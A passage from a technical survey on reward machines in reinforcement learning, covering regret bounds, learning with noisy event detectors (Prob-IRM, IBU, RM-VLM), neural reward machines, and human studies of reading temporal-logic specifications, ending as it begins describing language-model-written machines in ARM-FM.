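The penalty of $\sqrt{Q}$ is less certain. Lin and Zhang write that a standard algorithm on the product process can do no better than $\sqrt{HQOAT}$, citing a lower bound for general MDPs. But Bourel, Jonsson and colleagues point out in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Reward Machines with Low Regret* that the hard examples behind such a bound are not product processes of any reward machine. The standard algorithm's guarantee contains $\sqrt{Q}$, and the rough calculation above suggests that its losses do too, but neither that calculation nor the general lower bound proves it.

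The leading term also needs time to dominate. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the second term is smaller than the first only if $T \ge H^3O^3A^2$, and the third only if $OA \ge H$. For a 4 by 4 grid with four actions and episodes of 10 steps, the first condition means

$$10^3 \times 16^3 \times 4^2 \approx 65.5 \text{ million steps}$$

or 6.5 million episodes. The constants make this far worse. With $Q = 9$ and $\rho = 0.05$, the first term overtakes the second only after about $1.5 \times 10^{14}$ steps. Regret can never exceed $T$, because rewards are at most 1 per step, and the bound is above this trivial limit for the first 800 billion steps. Constants in such proofs are usually very loose, so the theorem is informative about how regret grows with the size of the problem but not about how much an agent will lose in practice.

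### The warehouse and river experiments

Lin and Zhang tested UCBVI-PRM in three warehouses and in three versions of RiverSwim, a chain of positions in which swimming right only sometimes succeeds and swimming left always does. The river task has a deterministic machine that rewards visiting both ends in sequence. Each result is an average over 16 runs, and the plots in their conference slides cover 10,000 episodes.

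| Environment | $H$ | Steps in the experiment | $H^3O^3A^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| River, 5 positions | 10 | 100,000 | 500,000 |
| River, 10 positions | 20 | 200,000 | 32 million |
| River, 15 positions | 30 | 300,000 | 365 million |
| Warehouse, 3 by 3 | 9 | 90,000 | 13 million |
| Warehouse, 4 by 4 | 12 | 120,000 | 177 million |
| Warehouse, 5 by 5 | 15 | 150,000 | 1.3 billion |

In the warehouses, UCBVI-PRM had lower regret than UCBVI on the product process, and its lead grew with the size of the grid. In the river, the baselines were two algorithms from earlier work by Bourel and colleagues. UCBVI-PRM had no clear advantage over them in the shortest river, but it outperformed them in the longer rivers by a margin that grew with length.

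All six experiments were too short to meet the condition, by a factor of 5 in the shortest river and almost 9,000 in the largest warehouse. Lin and Zhang also changed the theorem's bonus by multiplying it by a coefficient, chosen from six candidates for each algorithm. The best value for both UCBVI-PRM and UCBVI was 0.001, the smallest candidate.

The formula shows why the full bonus would not have worked. In the 4 by 4 warehouse, the average field-action pair has 1,500 visits by the end of the run. With $\rho = 0.05$, its bonus is still above 1.8 per step, although a delivery earns only 1. Over seven steps, these bonuses add up to more than the cap of $H = 12$, so early in the episode every action would look equally good.

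The experiments are therefore good evidence that sharing data across machine states helps, but weak evidence that the new bonus does. UCBVI-PRM differs from the warehouse baseline in both respects, but the bonus was cut to a thousandth of its size, so the shared data probably account for most of the difference in performance.

### One unbroken run with an unknown machine

Bourel and colleagues drop two of these assumptions. Their agent never starts a new episode, and it does not know the machine's transition probabilities, although it still sees the machine's current state. In their example, an agent takes laundry to a washing machine that works with probability 0.95 if the agent has an access card and 0.01 otherwise, and the agent has to learn these probabilities by trial and error.

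Without episodes, regret compares the rewards with the best long-run average $g^*$:

$$\text{Regret}(T) = T g^* - \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t$$

The UCRL-PRM algorithm keeps two sets of counts, one for where each action leads in the environment and one for where each label leads in the machine. It uses these counts to build a set of plausible models, then follows the policy with the highest average reward in any of them. It computes a new policy when the count of some pair has doubled. Searching over both kinds of probability at once is NP-hard in general, so the algorithm uses a slightly larger set of models that it can search efficiently.

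The bound depends on the diameter $D$ of the product process. To find it, take the expected number of steps of the quickest policy from one pair of environment state and machine state to another, and choose the two pairs for which this number is largest. If at most $E$ labels matter in any machine state, the regret of one version of UCRL-PRM grows as

$$D\sqrt{(O^2A + Q^2E)\,T}$$

up to logarithms, compared with $D\,QO\sqrt{AT}$ for UCRL2, the standard algorithm it extends. For $O = 16$, $A = 4$, $Q = 9$ and $E = 3$, the factor next to $D\sqrt{T}$ falls from 288 to about 36. The agent pays for learning the environment plus learning the machine, instead of for every combination of the two.

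For deterministic machines, a finer measure can replace $D$ in the main term. An error about the environment affects only the next step, and the machine can reach only a few states in one step, so only the travel time between pairs with those machine states matters. In one of the paper's examples, the machine's states form a ring. With 20 states and a 10% chance per step of changing position in the environment, $D$ is about 101, but the restricted travel time is at most about 21, whatever the size of the ring.

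Bourel and colleagues also prove a lower bound of order $\sqrt{DOAT}$, which holds even if the agent knows the machine and its rewards. Their hard example is a machine with one cycle of states that gives reward and another that gives none. One of roughly $OA$ choices makes the rewarding cycle slightly more likely, but the choice has an effect only when the machine is back at its starting state. The agent therefore has to go through a whole cycle before it can test another choice.

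$Q$ does not appear in this lower bound, but in the example $D$ grows in proportion to $Q$. A task with a long machine can therefore still take a lot of experience to learn when the machine is known, because feedback arrives rarely. The same applies to UCBVI-PRM, because its bound includes $H$ and a task with more stages usually needs longer episodes. The lower bound uses a deterministic machine, and Bourel and colleagues expect it to be too low for probabilistic ones.

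### QR-Max and the number of visits

The most recent algorithm of this kind is QR-Max, which Trapasso and colleagues published in December 2025. With discounted rewards and a deterministic machine, its guarantee limits the number of steps on which the agent's policy is more than $\varepsilon$ worse than the best one. This is a different type of guarantee from the regret bounds, so it does not improve them.

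QR-Max extends R-Max, which assumes the highest possible value for a state-action pair until it has seen the pair a fixed number of times, 39 in the experiments. On a 15 by 15 grid with four actions and eight machine states, R-Max on the product process needs up to $225 \times 8 \times 4 \times 39 = 280{,}800$ observations. QR-Max counts visits to the environment separately and learns each machine transition from one observation, so it needs at most $225 \times 4 \times 39 + 225 \times 8 = 36{,}900$.

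It also doesn't need the machine in advance, as long as it sees the machine's state. A variant called QR-MaxRM does have the machine and uses it, as QRM does, to generate experience for other machine states. On the largest OfficeWorld map, the average number of steps to a policy statistically indistinguishable from the best one was:

| Algorithm | Coffee to the office | Visit A, B, C and D, then bring mail and coffee |
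|---|---|---|
| R-Max on the product process | 201,731 | 1,581,301 |
| QRM | 297,975 | 891,160 |
| QR-Max | 98,663 | 159,597 |
| QR-MaxRM | 33,815 | 14,717 |

R-Max and QR-Max use the same threshold, so they can be compared directly. The benefit of sharing grows from a factor of 2 on the short task to a factor of 10 on the long one.

QR-MaxRM's result is stranger, because the harder task takes fewer steps. Across all three maps, QR-MaxRM is about 3 times as fast as QR-Max on tasks with three machine states, 5 times on tasks with five, and 9 to 11 times on the task with nine. One would expect this pattern if each real step counts once per machine state towards the 39 visits. The extra counts add no new information about the environment, so much of the gain may come from an effectively lower threshold.

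Even 39 visits are far fewer than the proof requires. For rewards up to 1, $\gamma = 0.9$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and a 5% chance of failure, the formula in the appendix requires at least 13 million visits to each pair on this grid.

### Exploring before any reward is given

A warehouse robot may have many tasks, some of which may not exist yet. In reward-free exploration, the agent first learns how the environment works without any reward, and then plans for whatever task arrives. Earlier guarantees covered only Markovian rewards. Lin and Zhang extend them to rewards that depend on the history in any way.

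For each environment state, the agent gives itself a reward of 1 for being there and uses an ordinary learning algorithm to find policies that visit the state often. It modifies these policies to pick a random action in that state. After doing this for every state, it runs policies drawn at random from the collection and estimates $p$ from the recorded transitions. The estimates stay poor for states that no policy can reach with reasonable probability, but these states hardly affect any policy's return.

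The proof has to show that a policy earns nearly the same in the estimated model as in the real environment. The usual argument compares the values of next states, but with a history-dependent reward, a state alone has no fixed value. Lin and Zhang compare whole trajectories instead. They replace the true probabilities with the estimated ones one step at a time and add up the changes:

$$\big|\hat J(\pi) - J(\pi)\big| \le G \sum_{m=1}^{H} \sum_{s,a,s'} \big|\hat p(s' \mid s,a) - p(s' \mid s,a)\big|\; \mu^\pi_m(s,a)$$

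Here $\mu^\pi_m(s,a)$ is the probability that policy $\pi$ takes action $a$ in state $s$ at step $m$, and $G$ is the largest expected total reward of any trajectory. The reward enters only through $G$, so its dependence on the past makes no difference.

Planning can still be hard for an arbitrary history-dependent reward, but with a reward machine the agent can solve the product process exactly by value iteration. The resulting policy is within $\varepsilon$ of optimal.

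This generality requires many exploration episodes. For small $\varepsilon$, their number grows as $O^5A^3H^2G^2/\varepsilon^2$. Doubling the number of environment states multiplies it by 32, compared with 4 in the earlier result for Markovian rewards, because the agent must estimate every transition well and not just the average value of what follows. For the 4 by 4 grid with four actions, $H = 10$, $G = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the formula gives about 670 billion episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. Lin and Zhang's experiments do not include this method, so the number of episodes it needs in practice is unknown.

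## Learning when events are detected unreliably

SRMI copes with noisy prices and $L^*$ with random state changes, but both treat every label as correct, and real detectors make mistakes.

A wrong label does more damage than a noisy reward. If the reward for selling one load of platinum in Mining is 0.2 too low, one table entry is slightly off until later sales average out the error. If the detector reports equipment that isn't there, the reward machine moves to $v_1$ and no label leads back to $v_I$, so the agent bases every later decision on the wrong machine state. It walks over platinum it can't dig up, goes to the market and earns nothing.

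False alarms are a bigger problem in longer episodes. If each step has a 1% chance of a false alarm, an agent that searches for 100 steps has a $1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$ chance of at least one.

### What a detection is worth

*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* works through an example from OfficeWorld. Two of the grid's 108 fields have a coffee machine. The coffee sensor is right 99% of the time, both on coffee fields and elsewhere. If it reports coffee, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the agent is really on a coffee field:

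$$P(\text{coffee} \mid \text{detected}) = \frac{0.99 \times \frac{2}{108}}{0.99 \times \frac{2}{108} + 0.01 \times \frac{106}{108}} = \frac{1.98}{1.98 + 1.06} \approx 0.65$$

Because coffee fields are rare, false alarms from the other 106 fields are more than half as common as correct detections. If the sensor detects nothing, the probability of coffee is 0.0002.

The method keeps the prior fixed at 2/108, which treats all fields as equally likely. An agent that has learned to walk to the coffee machine is there more often than this prior implies, so its detections are correct with a probability higher than 0.65.

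### A belief over machine states

An agent that is unsure of the label is also unsure of the machine state, so it keeps a machine-state belief $b$. With weak coffee, the uncertainty came from the machine's random moves. Here the machine is deterministic and the uncertainty comes from the labels:

$$b_{t+1}(v') = \sum_{v} \;\sum_{\ell \,:\, \delta(v,\ell) = v'} b_t(v)\, P_t(\ell)$$

$P_t(\ell)$ is the probability that $\ell$ is the true label at this step. The method assumes that the probability of each event depends only on that event's own sensor, so $P_t(\ell)$ is a product with one factor per event.

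In the coffee task, the agent starts with a belief of 0.9998 in "no coffee". After one detection, $0.9998 \times (1 - 0.6513) \approx 0.3486$ of the belief stays there and nearly all the rest moves to "has coffee". If the agent then bumps into a wall and the sensor reports coffee twice more on the same field, the belief keeps moving:

| After | No coffee | Has coffee | Task done |
|---|---|---|---|
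| the first detection | 0.3486 | 0.6513 | 0.0001 |
| the second | 0.1215 | 0.8783 | 0.0002 |
| the third | 0.0424 | 0.9573 | 0.0003 |

The paper presents this as a flaw, since the agent has not moved and has learned nothing new. Whether it has learned something depends on the sensor. If the error is a fixed property of the field, as with a classifier that always misreads the same image, the second detection is worthless. If the sensor makes fresh errors at each reading, the second detection is strong evidence. The update is wrong in both cases, because it treats each step as a new chance for coffee to be there:

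| Second reading on the same field | Belief in coffee after the update | Correct value, fresh errors | Correct value, fixed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| coffee | 0.88 | 0.995 | 0.65 |
| nothing | 0.65 | 0.02 | cannot happen |

The second row is more worrying. A reading of "nothing" should almost cancel the first detection, but the belief in "has coffee" can't decrease because the machine has no transition from that state to "no coffee".

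### A known machine with uncertain labels

The update comes from earlier work by Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, which gave agents the right reward machine and a fallible detector. The agents received the true rewards during training but had to rely on the detector alone afterwards.

Learning with unreliable event detection is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) whose hidden state is the pair of environment state and machine state. When the detector computes its output from what the agent has already observed, the agent could in principle do without it, and the choice of detector provably does not change the best policy. In practice, a good detector makes the policy much easier to learn.

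The paper compares three ways of tracking the machine state. The naive method treats the detector's most likely output as correct. Independent belief updating (IBU) is the update described above. Temporal dependency modelling (TDM) trains a recurrent neural network, which has an internal memory, to predict the machine state from the whole history.

IBU's beliefs become wrong when the robot that can't tell gold from fool's gold digs at the same square repeatedly. If the robot gives the square a 30% chance of holding gold, then after one dig IBU correctly assigns a probability of 0.3 to having found gold. But IBU treats each further dig as an independent chance, so after $k$ digs its belief is $1 - 0.7^k$. After five digs this is 0.83, although the true probability is still 0.3. Li and colleagues proved that in some partially observable environments, no detector can make IBU's beliefs correct.

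The experiments used a small gold-mining grid and three larger environments, with 8 runs each. TDM did about as well as an agent with perfect labels in all of them. An agent with a recurrent policy and no access to the machine made little progress in any. The other two methods, the naive one and IBU, had mixed results. In a driving task, the naive agent often ran a red light that it couldn't see while reversing, whereas IBU kept track of the risk and learned to wait. In a cleaning task, IBU failed because the probability it assigned to the chores being done rose with every step the agent spent outside the kitchen. The naive agent assumed they were not done and went in to look.

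In the third environment, a robot car had to touch only the pillar of the colour named in its instructions and then enter a portal, with a penalty for touching a wrong pillar. All three methods learned good policies, although only TDM tracked the machine state accurately on random trajectories. The detectors were least certain near the distance at which a pillar counted as touched, so a trained agent could avoid the uncertainty by driving closer.

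TDM's advantage depends on labelled training data. Its network learned from 2,000 episodes per environment, or between 103,000 and 3.7 million steps, each labelled with the true machine state. The network must be retrained for each new machine. Such data may not exist for a robot whose events nobody can label reliably.

### How Prob-IRM learns the machine

Prob-IRM (probabilistic induction of reward machines) learns the reward machine itself from noisy labels. *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (Parać, Nodari and colleagues, 2024) introduced it with Q-tables, which required rounding the beliefs. The October 2026 version uses a neural network trained with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard method for improving a policy in small steps. The network takes the environment state and the belief as inputs, so it also works in continuous environments.

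Besides independent sensors, Prob-IRM assumes that the agent always knows whether an episode has succeeded, failed or not finished. The paper suggests that a human supervisor could provide this information. The reward is 1 for success, −1 for failure and 0 otherwise. Because these outcomes are certain, the learner can check its uncertain labels against them, much as JIRP uses exact rewards as a check. But a machine with only these three rewards can't represent that platinum sells for more than gold. Prob-IRM therefore doesn't replace SRMI, and neither method handles noisy labels and noisy rewards together.

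To learn a machine, Prob-IRM first turns each noisy trace into ten definite ones. At every step, it includes each event with that event's probability. It then removes empty labels and merges immediate repetitions. For example, if a noisy trace gives picking up coffee a probability of 0.8 and then reaching the office a probability of 1, about eight of the ten new traces will be "coffee, office" and about two will be "office", and all ten count as successes.

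The resulting examples contradict each other. "Office" also appears in traces from unfinished episodes in which the agent passed through the office empty-handed. JIRP would find no machine that fits. Prob-IRM instead gives each example a penalty and looks for the machine with the lowest total score:

$$\text{score} = \text{length of the rules} + \text{penalties of the examples it gets wrong}$$

A trace that turns up more often gets a higher penalty. Prob-IRM also balances the three types of outcome, so that a few successes aren't swamped by many unfinished episodes. Suppose there are only two types so far, with 100 traces from successes and 200 from unfinished episodes. The default budget of 3,200 penalty points then gives each type 1,600. If 20 of the successes and 60 of the unfinished traces read "office", the two obvious candidates compare as follows:

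| Candidate machine | What it gets wrong | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| the office alone completes the task | 60 of 200 unfinished traces | 480 |
| first coffee, then the office | 20 of 100 successes | 320 |

The correct machine needs an extra state and a few more rules, which add only a few points, so it scores better. With a budget of 10 points instead of 3,200, the penalties would differ by half a point, and the shorter machine would score better.

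Prob-IRM searches for the machine with ILASP, a program for inductive logic programming. ILASP looks for a set of logical rules that explains a set of examples, and here the rules describe the machine's transitions. JIRP adds states only when the search fails, which would not work here because a search limited to too few states still finds a machine, but one that incurs more penalties. Prob-IRM therefore allows up to ten states from the start.

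Once the agent has a decent policy, it mostly repeats one route, so its new traces contain little information about the alternatives. Prob-IRM therefore also generates examples from paths through the current machine, giving them a quarter of the weight of the agent's traces. On the hardest WaterWorld task, this made learning much faster.

### When to relearn, and shaping over beliefs

SRMI reconsiders its machine after a single counterexample. With noisy labels, even a correct machine produces apparent counterexamples, so Prob-IRM measures how surprised the machine is on average. At the end of each episode, it takes the belief that the machine assigned to the actual outcome and computes the cross-entropy:

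$$\text{error} = -\ln b(\text{actual outcome})$$

When an episode succeeds, the error is 0.11 if the belief in success was 0.9, and 1.2 if it was 0.3. Once the average error since the last change exceeds 0.6, ILASP searches for a new machine. The agent adopts the new machine only if it has a better score than the old one, and then relearns its policy from scratch. A minimum number of episodes must pass between searches. With these safeguards, the exact threshold made little difference in the experiments.

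The agent also receives shaping rewards. The potential of a machine state is the number of states minus the length of the shortest path to success, and the potential of a belief is the average of the state potentials, weighted by their probabilities. In a machine with states for "no coffee", "has coffee", "success" and "failure", the first two have potentials 2 and 3. If the agent picks up coffee and the detection is certain, it earns a bonus of $0.99 \times 3 - 2 = 0.97$. If the detection leaves a belief of 0.65 in "has coffee" and 0.35 in "no coffee", the bonus is $0.99 \times 2.65 - 2 \approx 0.62$.

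This works less well with the paper's handcrafted reward machine for the coffee task, which has an extra transition directly from "no coffee" to "success" in case one field contains both coffee and the office. The states before and after fetching coffee are therefore both one transition from success and have the same potential, so fetching coffee earns no bonus.

The potentials also differ between endings, although the theorem of Ng, Harada and Russell requires them to be the same. Success has the highest potential and failure a very low one, so the shaping as described makes success more attractive and failure less attractive. This still pushes the agent in the right direction in the coffee task, but it could deter an agent from a risky short cut that was worth taking. In an ablation on the coffee task, shaping sped up learning and slightly raised the final returns.

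### Experiments in OfficeWorld and WaterWorld

The experiments use three OfficeWorld tasks on randomly generated maps: coffee, coffee and mail, and visiting A, B, C and D in order. They also use three tasks in WaterWorld, the box of moving coloured balls from the QRM experiments. In these, the agent has to touch red, green and blue in order (RGB); red, green, blue and cyan in order (RGBC); or red before green, with blue at any time (RG-B).

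The experiments compare Prob-IRM with three other agents. ISA learns a reward machine with the same logic-based approach but treats every label as correct. Recurrent PPO uses memory in its neural network instead of a reward machine. The third agent has a correct handcrafted machine and keeps a belief over its states, so comparing Prob-IRM with it shows how much performance Prob-IRM loses by having to learn the machine.

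The noise levels are 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8. Each is the probability that a detection is correct, not the sensor's overall accuracy, which can be much higher. With two coffee fields out of 108, a confidence of 0.8 corresponds to a sensor that is right 99.5% of the time, and 0.9 to one that is right 99.8%. The 99% sensor in the worked example would be noisier than any of these. In the main experiments, only the sensor for the first event was noisy, except in the coffee and mail task, where the sensors for both items were.

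| Task | Prob-IRM | ISA | Recurrent PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | solves it at all levels | much worse with noise | never reliable |
| Coffee and mail | solves it at all levels | much worse with noise | fails |
| A, B, C, D | solves it at 1.0 and 0.9, worse at 0.8 | fails with noise | fails |
| RGB | solves it at all levels | much worse with noise | learns much more slowly |
| RG-B | solves it at all levels | much worse with noise | succeeds, but more slowly |
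| RGBC | solves it at all levels | fails even without noise | no progress |

Prob-IRM ended up close to the handcrafted machine in almost every case, though it took longer to get there in OfficeWorld. Its weaker result on A, B, C, D at 0.8 came from one difficult set of maps.

In five of the six tasks, ISA worked with perfect labels and broke down with noisy ones, so the noise caused the failure. In the sixth, RGBC, ISA failed even without noise, so that result is weak evidence about the effect of noise. ISA's creators had reported better results. The paper attributes the failure to its own parallel set-up, which gives ISA all conflicting examples at once and makes the search time out.

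The agent could also have turned probabilities into definite labels with a cut-off, a setting that a belief doesn't need. On the coffee task at a confidence of 0.8, a cut-off of 0.7 worked well, but a cut-off of 0.9 rejected every detection, so the agent learned nothing.

Logic-based learning took up a larger share of the running time in the hard cases. Its share was less than 1% on both coffee tasks, but averaged 27% for A, B, C, D at 0.8 and reached 75% in the worst run.

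### A learned machine that beat the correct one

In a further test on the coffee task, the sensors for coffee, the office and decorations were all noisy. Prob-IRM did better than the agent with the handcrafted machine, which was supposed to be the upper limit on performance.

The reason is that accumulated false alarms can end an episode early. An episode ends as soon as the agent's belief in the end states reaches 0.5. At a confidence of 0.8, one false coffee alarm followed by one false office alarm gives a belief in success of $0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.64$, so the episode ends even though the agent has delivered nothing. Smaller amounts of belief also shift towards success at every step. The machine that Prob-IRM learned moved belief towards success more slowly, so fewer episodes ended early.

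The handcrafted machine still described the task correctly, and with perfect labels it would have been hard to outperform. But an agent with noisy sensors uses the machine both to define the reward and to estimate its own progress, and a machine that defines the reward correctly can be fragile when used to estimate progress.

### Longer tasks and trained detectors

Prob-IRM performs much worse on longer tasks. When agents had to visit places in sequence, with a confidence of 0.8, they did well with up to three places, less well with four and very badly with five. A sampled trace contains all the required events with probability $0.8^3 \approx 0.51$ for three places and $0.8^5 \approx 0.33$ for five, and false alarms corrupt some of those traces. Longer tasks also produce fewer successes, so the learner has fewer clean examples.

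The most realistic test replaced the artificial sensors with linear classifiers trained on 1,000 random episodes of the coffee task. Their average F1 score, which combines missed events and false alarms into a number between 0 and 1, was 0.95 for mail, 0.94 for coffee, 0.72 for the office and 0.59 for decorations. Agents using the handcrafted machine and agents using Prob-IRM both learned suboptimal policies, and Prob-IRM performed only slightly worse. Most of the loss therefore came from poor detection, not from having to learn the machine. Classifiers like these also give the same output for the same input, so their errors repeat, and the belief update doesn't account for this.

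Prob-IRM also lacks a guarantee that ISA has. ISA provably finds a suitable machine after finitely many changes, because it has to fit every example. Prob-IRM may ignore examples, and the paper constructs a noise-free case in which it switches forever between two wrong machines. The task is to visit A or B. If the penalty budget is 10 and an extra transition adds a penalty of 6, ignoring the rarer of the two places always incurs a smaller penalty than adding a transition for it. The learned machine accepts only A until B becomes more common in the data, then only B, and so on. Each switch needs more new traces than the last, about 500 million by the hundredth, so an endless cycle is unlikely in practice. The agent seems more likely to keep a single wrong machine for a long time.

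Learning can also fail, whatever the noise level, when the agent can reach the office only by way of the coffee machine. Every trace that includes the office then also includes coffee, so the shortest machine leaves coffee out. That machine works in this building but would be wrong in one with a second entrance that bypasses the coffee machine.

### A better belief update

Parac, Ardon and colleagues (2026), in *RM-VLM*, tested the belief update on harder images in November 2026. Their detector is a vision-language model, a neural network that answers questions about pictures. In one of their environments, a simulated robot arm works with a drawer, a window, two lock buttons and a cube. The success rates, averaged over five runs, were:

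| Task | Naive | IBU | New update | Perfect labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer and the window | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Close both and lock them | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| Put the cube in the drawer | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Put the cube in the drawer, open the window | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

IBU, the update that Prob-IRM uses, performed no better than treating every label as true. The new update performed as well as learning with perfect labels in three of the four tasks.

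It improves on IBU by asking how likely the detector's report would be in each machine state. Suppose the agent gives the drawer a 20% chance of being unlocked, and the detector then reports that it is open. A locked drawer can't be open, so in that case the report must be a false alarm, which happens 1% of the time. If the drawer is unlocked, it is open half the time, and the detector notices an open drawer 90% of the time. The report then has probability $0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.01 = 0.455$. The belief that the drawer is unlocked becomes

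$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.455}{0.2 \times 0.455 + 0.8 \times 0.01} \approx 0.92$$

IBU would leave the belief in "locked" at 0.8, even though the agent is probably looking at an open drawer. The new update can recover when the detector misses an unlocking, and it can lower a belief that later reports contradict.

This takes more knowledge than IBU needs. Someone must specify which events can occur in which machine states, and Parac, Ardon and colleagues estimated the detector's error rates by checking its output against true labels. In these experiments, experts wrote both the machines and the rules about possible events. The update still treats errors at different steps as independent, so an image that the detector always misreads can skew it repeatedly. Closing and locking was the one task that required recognising a closed drawer and window, which the detector did least accurately, and no method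 of tracking the machine state made up for those errors.

In the two other environments, the detector was accurate enough that all the methods did about equally well. Parac, Ardon and colleagues then deliberately corrupted the labels in a simple grid world. With 2% of labels flipped, the success rates on two tasks were 79% and 85% with the new update, compared with 55% and 70% with the naive method.

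### Neural reward machines, which learn the detector

All these methods start with an existing detector. Verginis and colleagues improve the detector while learning the reward machine. They use a cut-off to turn its probabilities into definite labels, run an adapted version of JIRP, and revise their estimate of what is at each place as the agent revisits it. In a continuous environment, however, an agent almost never returns to exactly the same state.

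Neural reward machines learn a detector from rewards alone. In the original version, which Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco proposed in 2024, the designer supplies the reward machine. Suppose it is the coffee reward machine, and the agent has taken two routes to the office, earning 1 on the first and 0 on the second. For the machine to predict both rewards, the detector has to report coffee somewhere on the first route and nowhere on the second. Further episodes narrow down where on the first route it should report coffee.

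A neural network can learn this by gradient descent, adjusting its weights a little at a time to reduce the prediction error, if every step of the calculation is smooth. The detector therefore outputs a probability $p_{t,j}$ for each symbol $j$ instead of a definite label. The model then updates a belief over machine states and predicts the reward:

$$b_t = \sum_j p_{t,j}\; b_{t-1}\, T_j \qquad\qquad \hat r_t = b_t R$$

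The matrix $T_j$ contains the machine's transitions on symbol $j$, and $R$ gives the probability of each possible reward in each machine state. The first equation is IBU in matrix form, with one symbol per step.

*Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines* (Dewidar and Umili, 2025) drops the assumption that the machine is known. The model learns $T$ and $R$ together with the detector by comparing predicted and observed rewards. The policy receives the belief $b_t$ as an extra input.

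They tested the method on eight temporal-logic tasks, such as "visit $a$ and then $b$, and never touch $c$". The agent received either its coordinates or an image of the grid. Over five runs per task, the method generally earned more reward during training than an agent with a recurrent network. The gap was widest in tasks with things to avoid, probably because each violation produces an immediate penalty, which helps train the detector to recognize the event that just occurred. A single reward at the end of a task provides much less information for training the detector. *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2026) reports that training a neural reward machine's detector across many tasks reduces this problem.

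In the experiments, Dewidar and Umili gave the model the correct number of symbols, five, which a user in a new environment would rarely know. The number of machine states mattered much less, since 5 and 30 states gave almost the same rewards. The model also outputs rewards from a finite list, so the continuous prices in Mining would have to be rounded first.

The paper argues that its model is much easier to explain than a recurrent network, but it reports only training rewards and does not check whether the learned machines match the true ones. Even a perfect match would need interpretation, because the model can learn from rewards that symbol 3 must come before symbol 5, but someone has to look at the agent's observations to find out that symbol 3 means coffee.

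## Where reward machines come from

The guarantees for QRM and UCBVI-PRM hold for any reward machine the agent is given, even one that describes the wrong task. Algorithms such as SRMI infer the machine from rewards, but only work if the environment already gives the right rewards. If it doesn't, a person can write the machine, a language model can write it from a description of the task, or an algorithm can infer it by watching an agent that already does the task.

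### How accurately people write and read specifications

The closest controlled studies tested temporal logic, not reward machines. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, surveyed students on an applied logic course and researchers who already knew LTL. The participants translated short formulas into English, translated English into formulas, and judged whether a formula held for a given sequence of states. They made errors at these rates:

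| Task | 57 students | 29 researchers | 11 students thinking aloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a formula | 47% | 28% | 47% |
| Read a formula | 23% | 15% | 24% |
| Judge one sequence | 12% | 3% | 14% |

(The last row follows from the paper's counts of classified errors, so the true rates may be slightly higher.)

The most common writing error was to leave out "always". In Mining, a designer who writes $\neg T$ instead of $\mathsf{G}\neg T$ forbids a trap on the first step only, so a machine compiled from that formula would ignore later traps. Half of the 57 students thought $x\,\mathsf{U}\,y$ ("$x$ until $y$") could hold even if $y$ never happened, although the formula requires $y$ to happen. The students could check only the syntax of their formulas, so a designer with better tools might make fewer mistakes.

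Checking by reading whether a specification is safe is harder than translating it. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested people on this task using signal temporal logic, which adds numerical conditions and time limits to LTL. They showed 62 adults a capture-the-flag map and a specification that constrained the blue team's moves. In each of 30 cases, participants had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win, some would lose, or no plan could meet it.

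Average accuracy was 45%. Half of the specifications were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. The participants leaned towards that answer, and they were wrong more often than right on specifications that allowed a loss. Translating the formula into indented English or a decision tree made no significant difference. The 13 participants who were familiar with formal methods were very confident, whether right or wrong. Siu and his coauthors also looked at 25 papers that called formal specifications interpretable and found that none included a test of this on people.

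Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL*, tried to improve these results by making people work through examples. They recruited 55 adults and simplified the question to two answers, so guessing would score 50%. One group had to draw paths that obeyed the specification before answering. Another also got automatic feedback on whether its paths obeyed it, and a control group only read. The groups scored 66%, 67% and 62% respectively. The differences were not significant, although drawing paths roughly doubled the time people took. Without feedback, 34% of the paths broke the specification. One participant described a good strategy of imagining that the robot was "suicidal" and looking for a way it could get caught.

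These results weaken the claim that reward machines are readable, but they don't refute it. The formulas in the two game studies had between 17 and 97 symbols, and a five-row table like the one for Mining is probably easier to follow. A reader can also trace a single walk through a machine one label at a time, which resembles the task on which Greenman's participants did best. But a designer needs to know whether any walk earns a reward it shouldn't, which is a question about all walks, like the one participants found so hard. The decision tree, the format closest to a state diagram, didn't help. I expect people to follow a machine easily and still miss its faults.

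Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2026), in *Eventually, Understanding*, use the easier task to help with the harder one. Their method, PICK, starts with several candidate formulas, finds sequences on which two of them disagree, and asks a person which sequences are acceptable. One of their examples is "the red light is on in exactly one state, not necessarily the first", with two candidates:

$$r \wedge \mathsf{F}(\mathsf{G}\neg r) \qquad\qquad \neg r \;\mathsf{U}\; \big(r \wedge \mathsf{X}(\mathsf{G}\neg r)\big)$$

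Suppose the light is off, then on, then off forever. The second formula accepts this sequence, while the first rejects it because that formula requires the light to be on at the start. A person who understands the English sentence can choose between the formulas by judging whether the sequence fits it, without reading either formula. People with essentially no knowledge of LTL needed a median of 8 to 13 such judgements, depending on the number of candidates. PICK reports a problem if the person's answers rule out every candidate. It can still return a wrong formula if all the candidates share a mistake, because it never shows a sequence on which they agree.

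Experts benefit from examples too. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) reports that *STL Debugger*, a tool that displays behaviours satisfying a formula, helped logicians revise their own formulas for dangerous traffic situations.

### ARM-FM: machines written by a language model

Language models can write the machine instead. *Reward Shaping and Action Masking for Compositional Tasks* (2026) cites several earlier systems that generated reward machines by prompting a model with a few examples. Creus Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues (2025), in *ARM-FM*, went further and had the model write the event detectors as well. They used GPT-4o for all the main experiments except those that trained one agent on many tasks. ARM-FM works as follows:

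1. The model receives a description of the task and an image of the environment, and writes a reward machine in a fixed text format.
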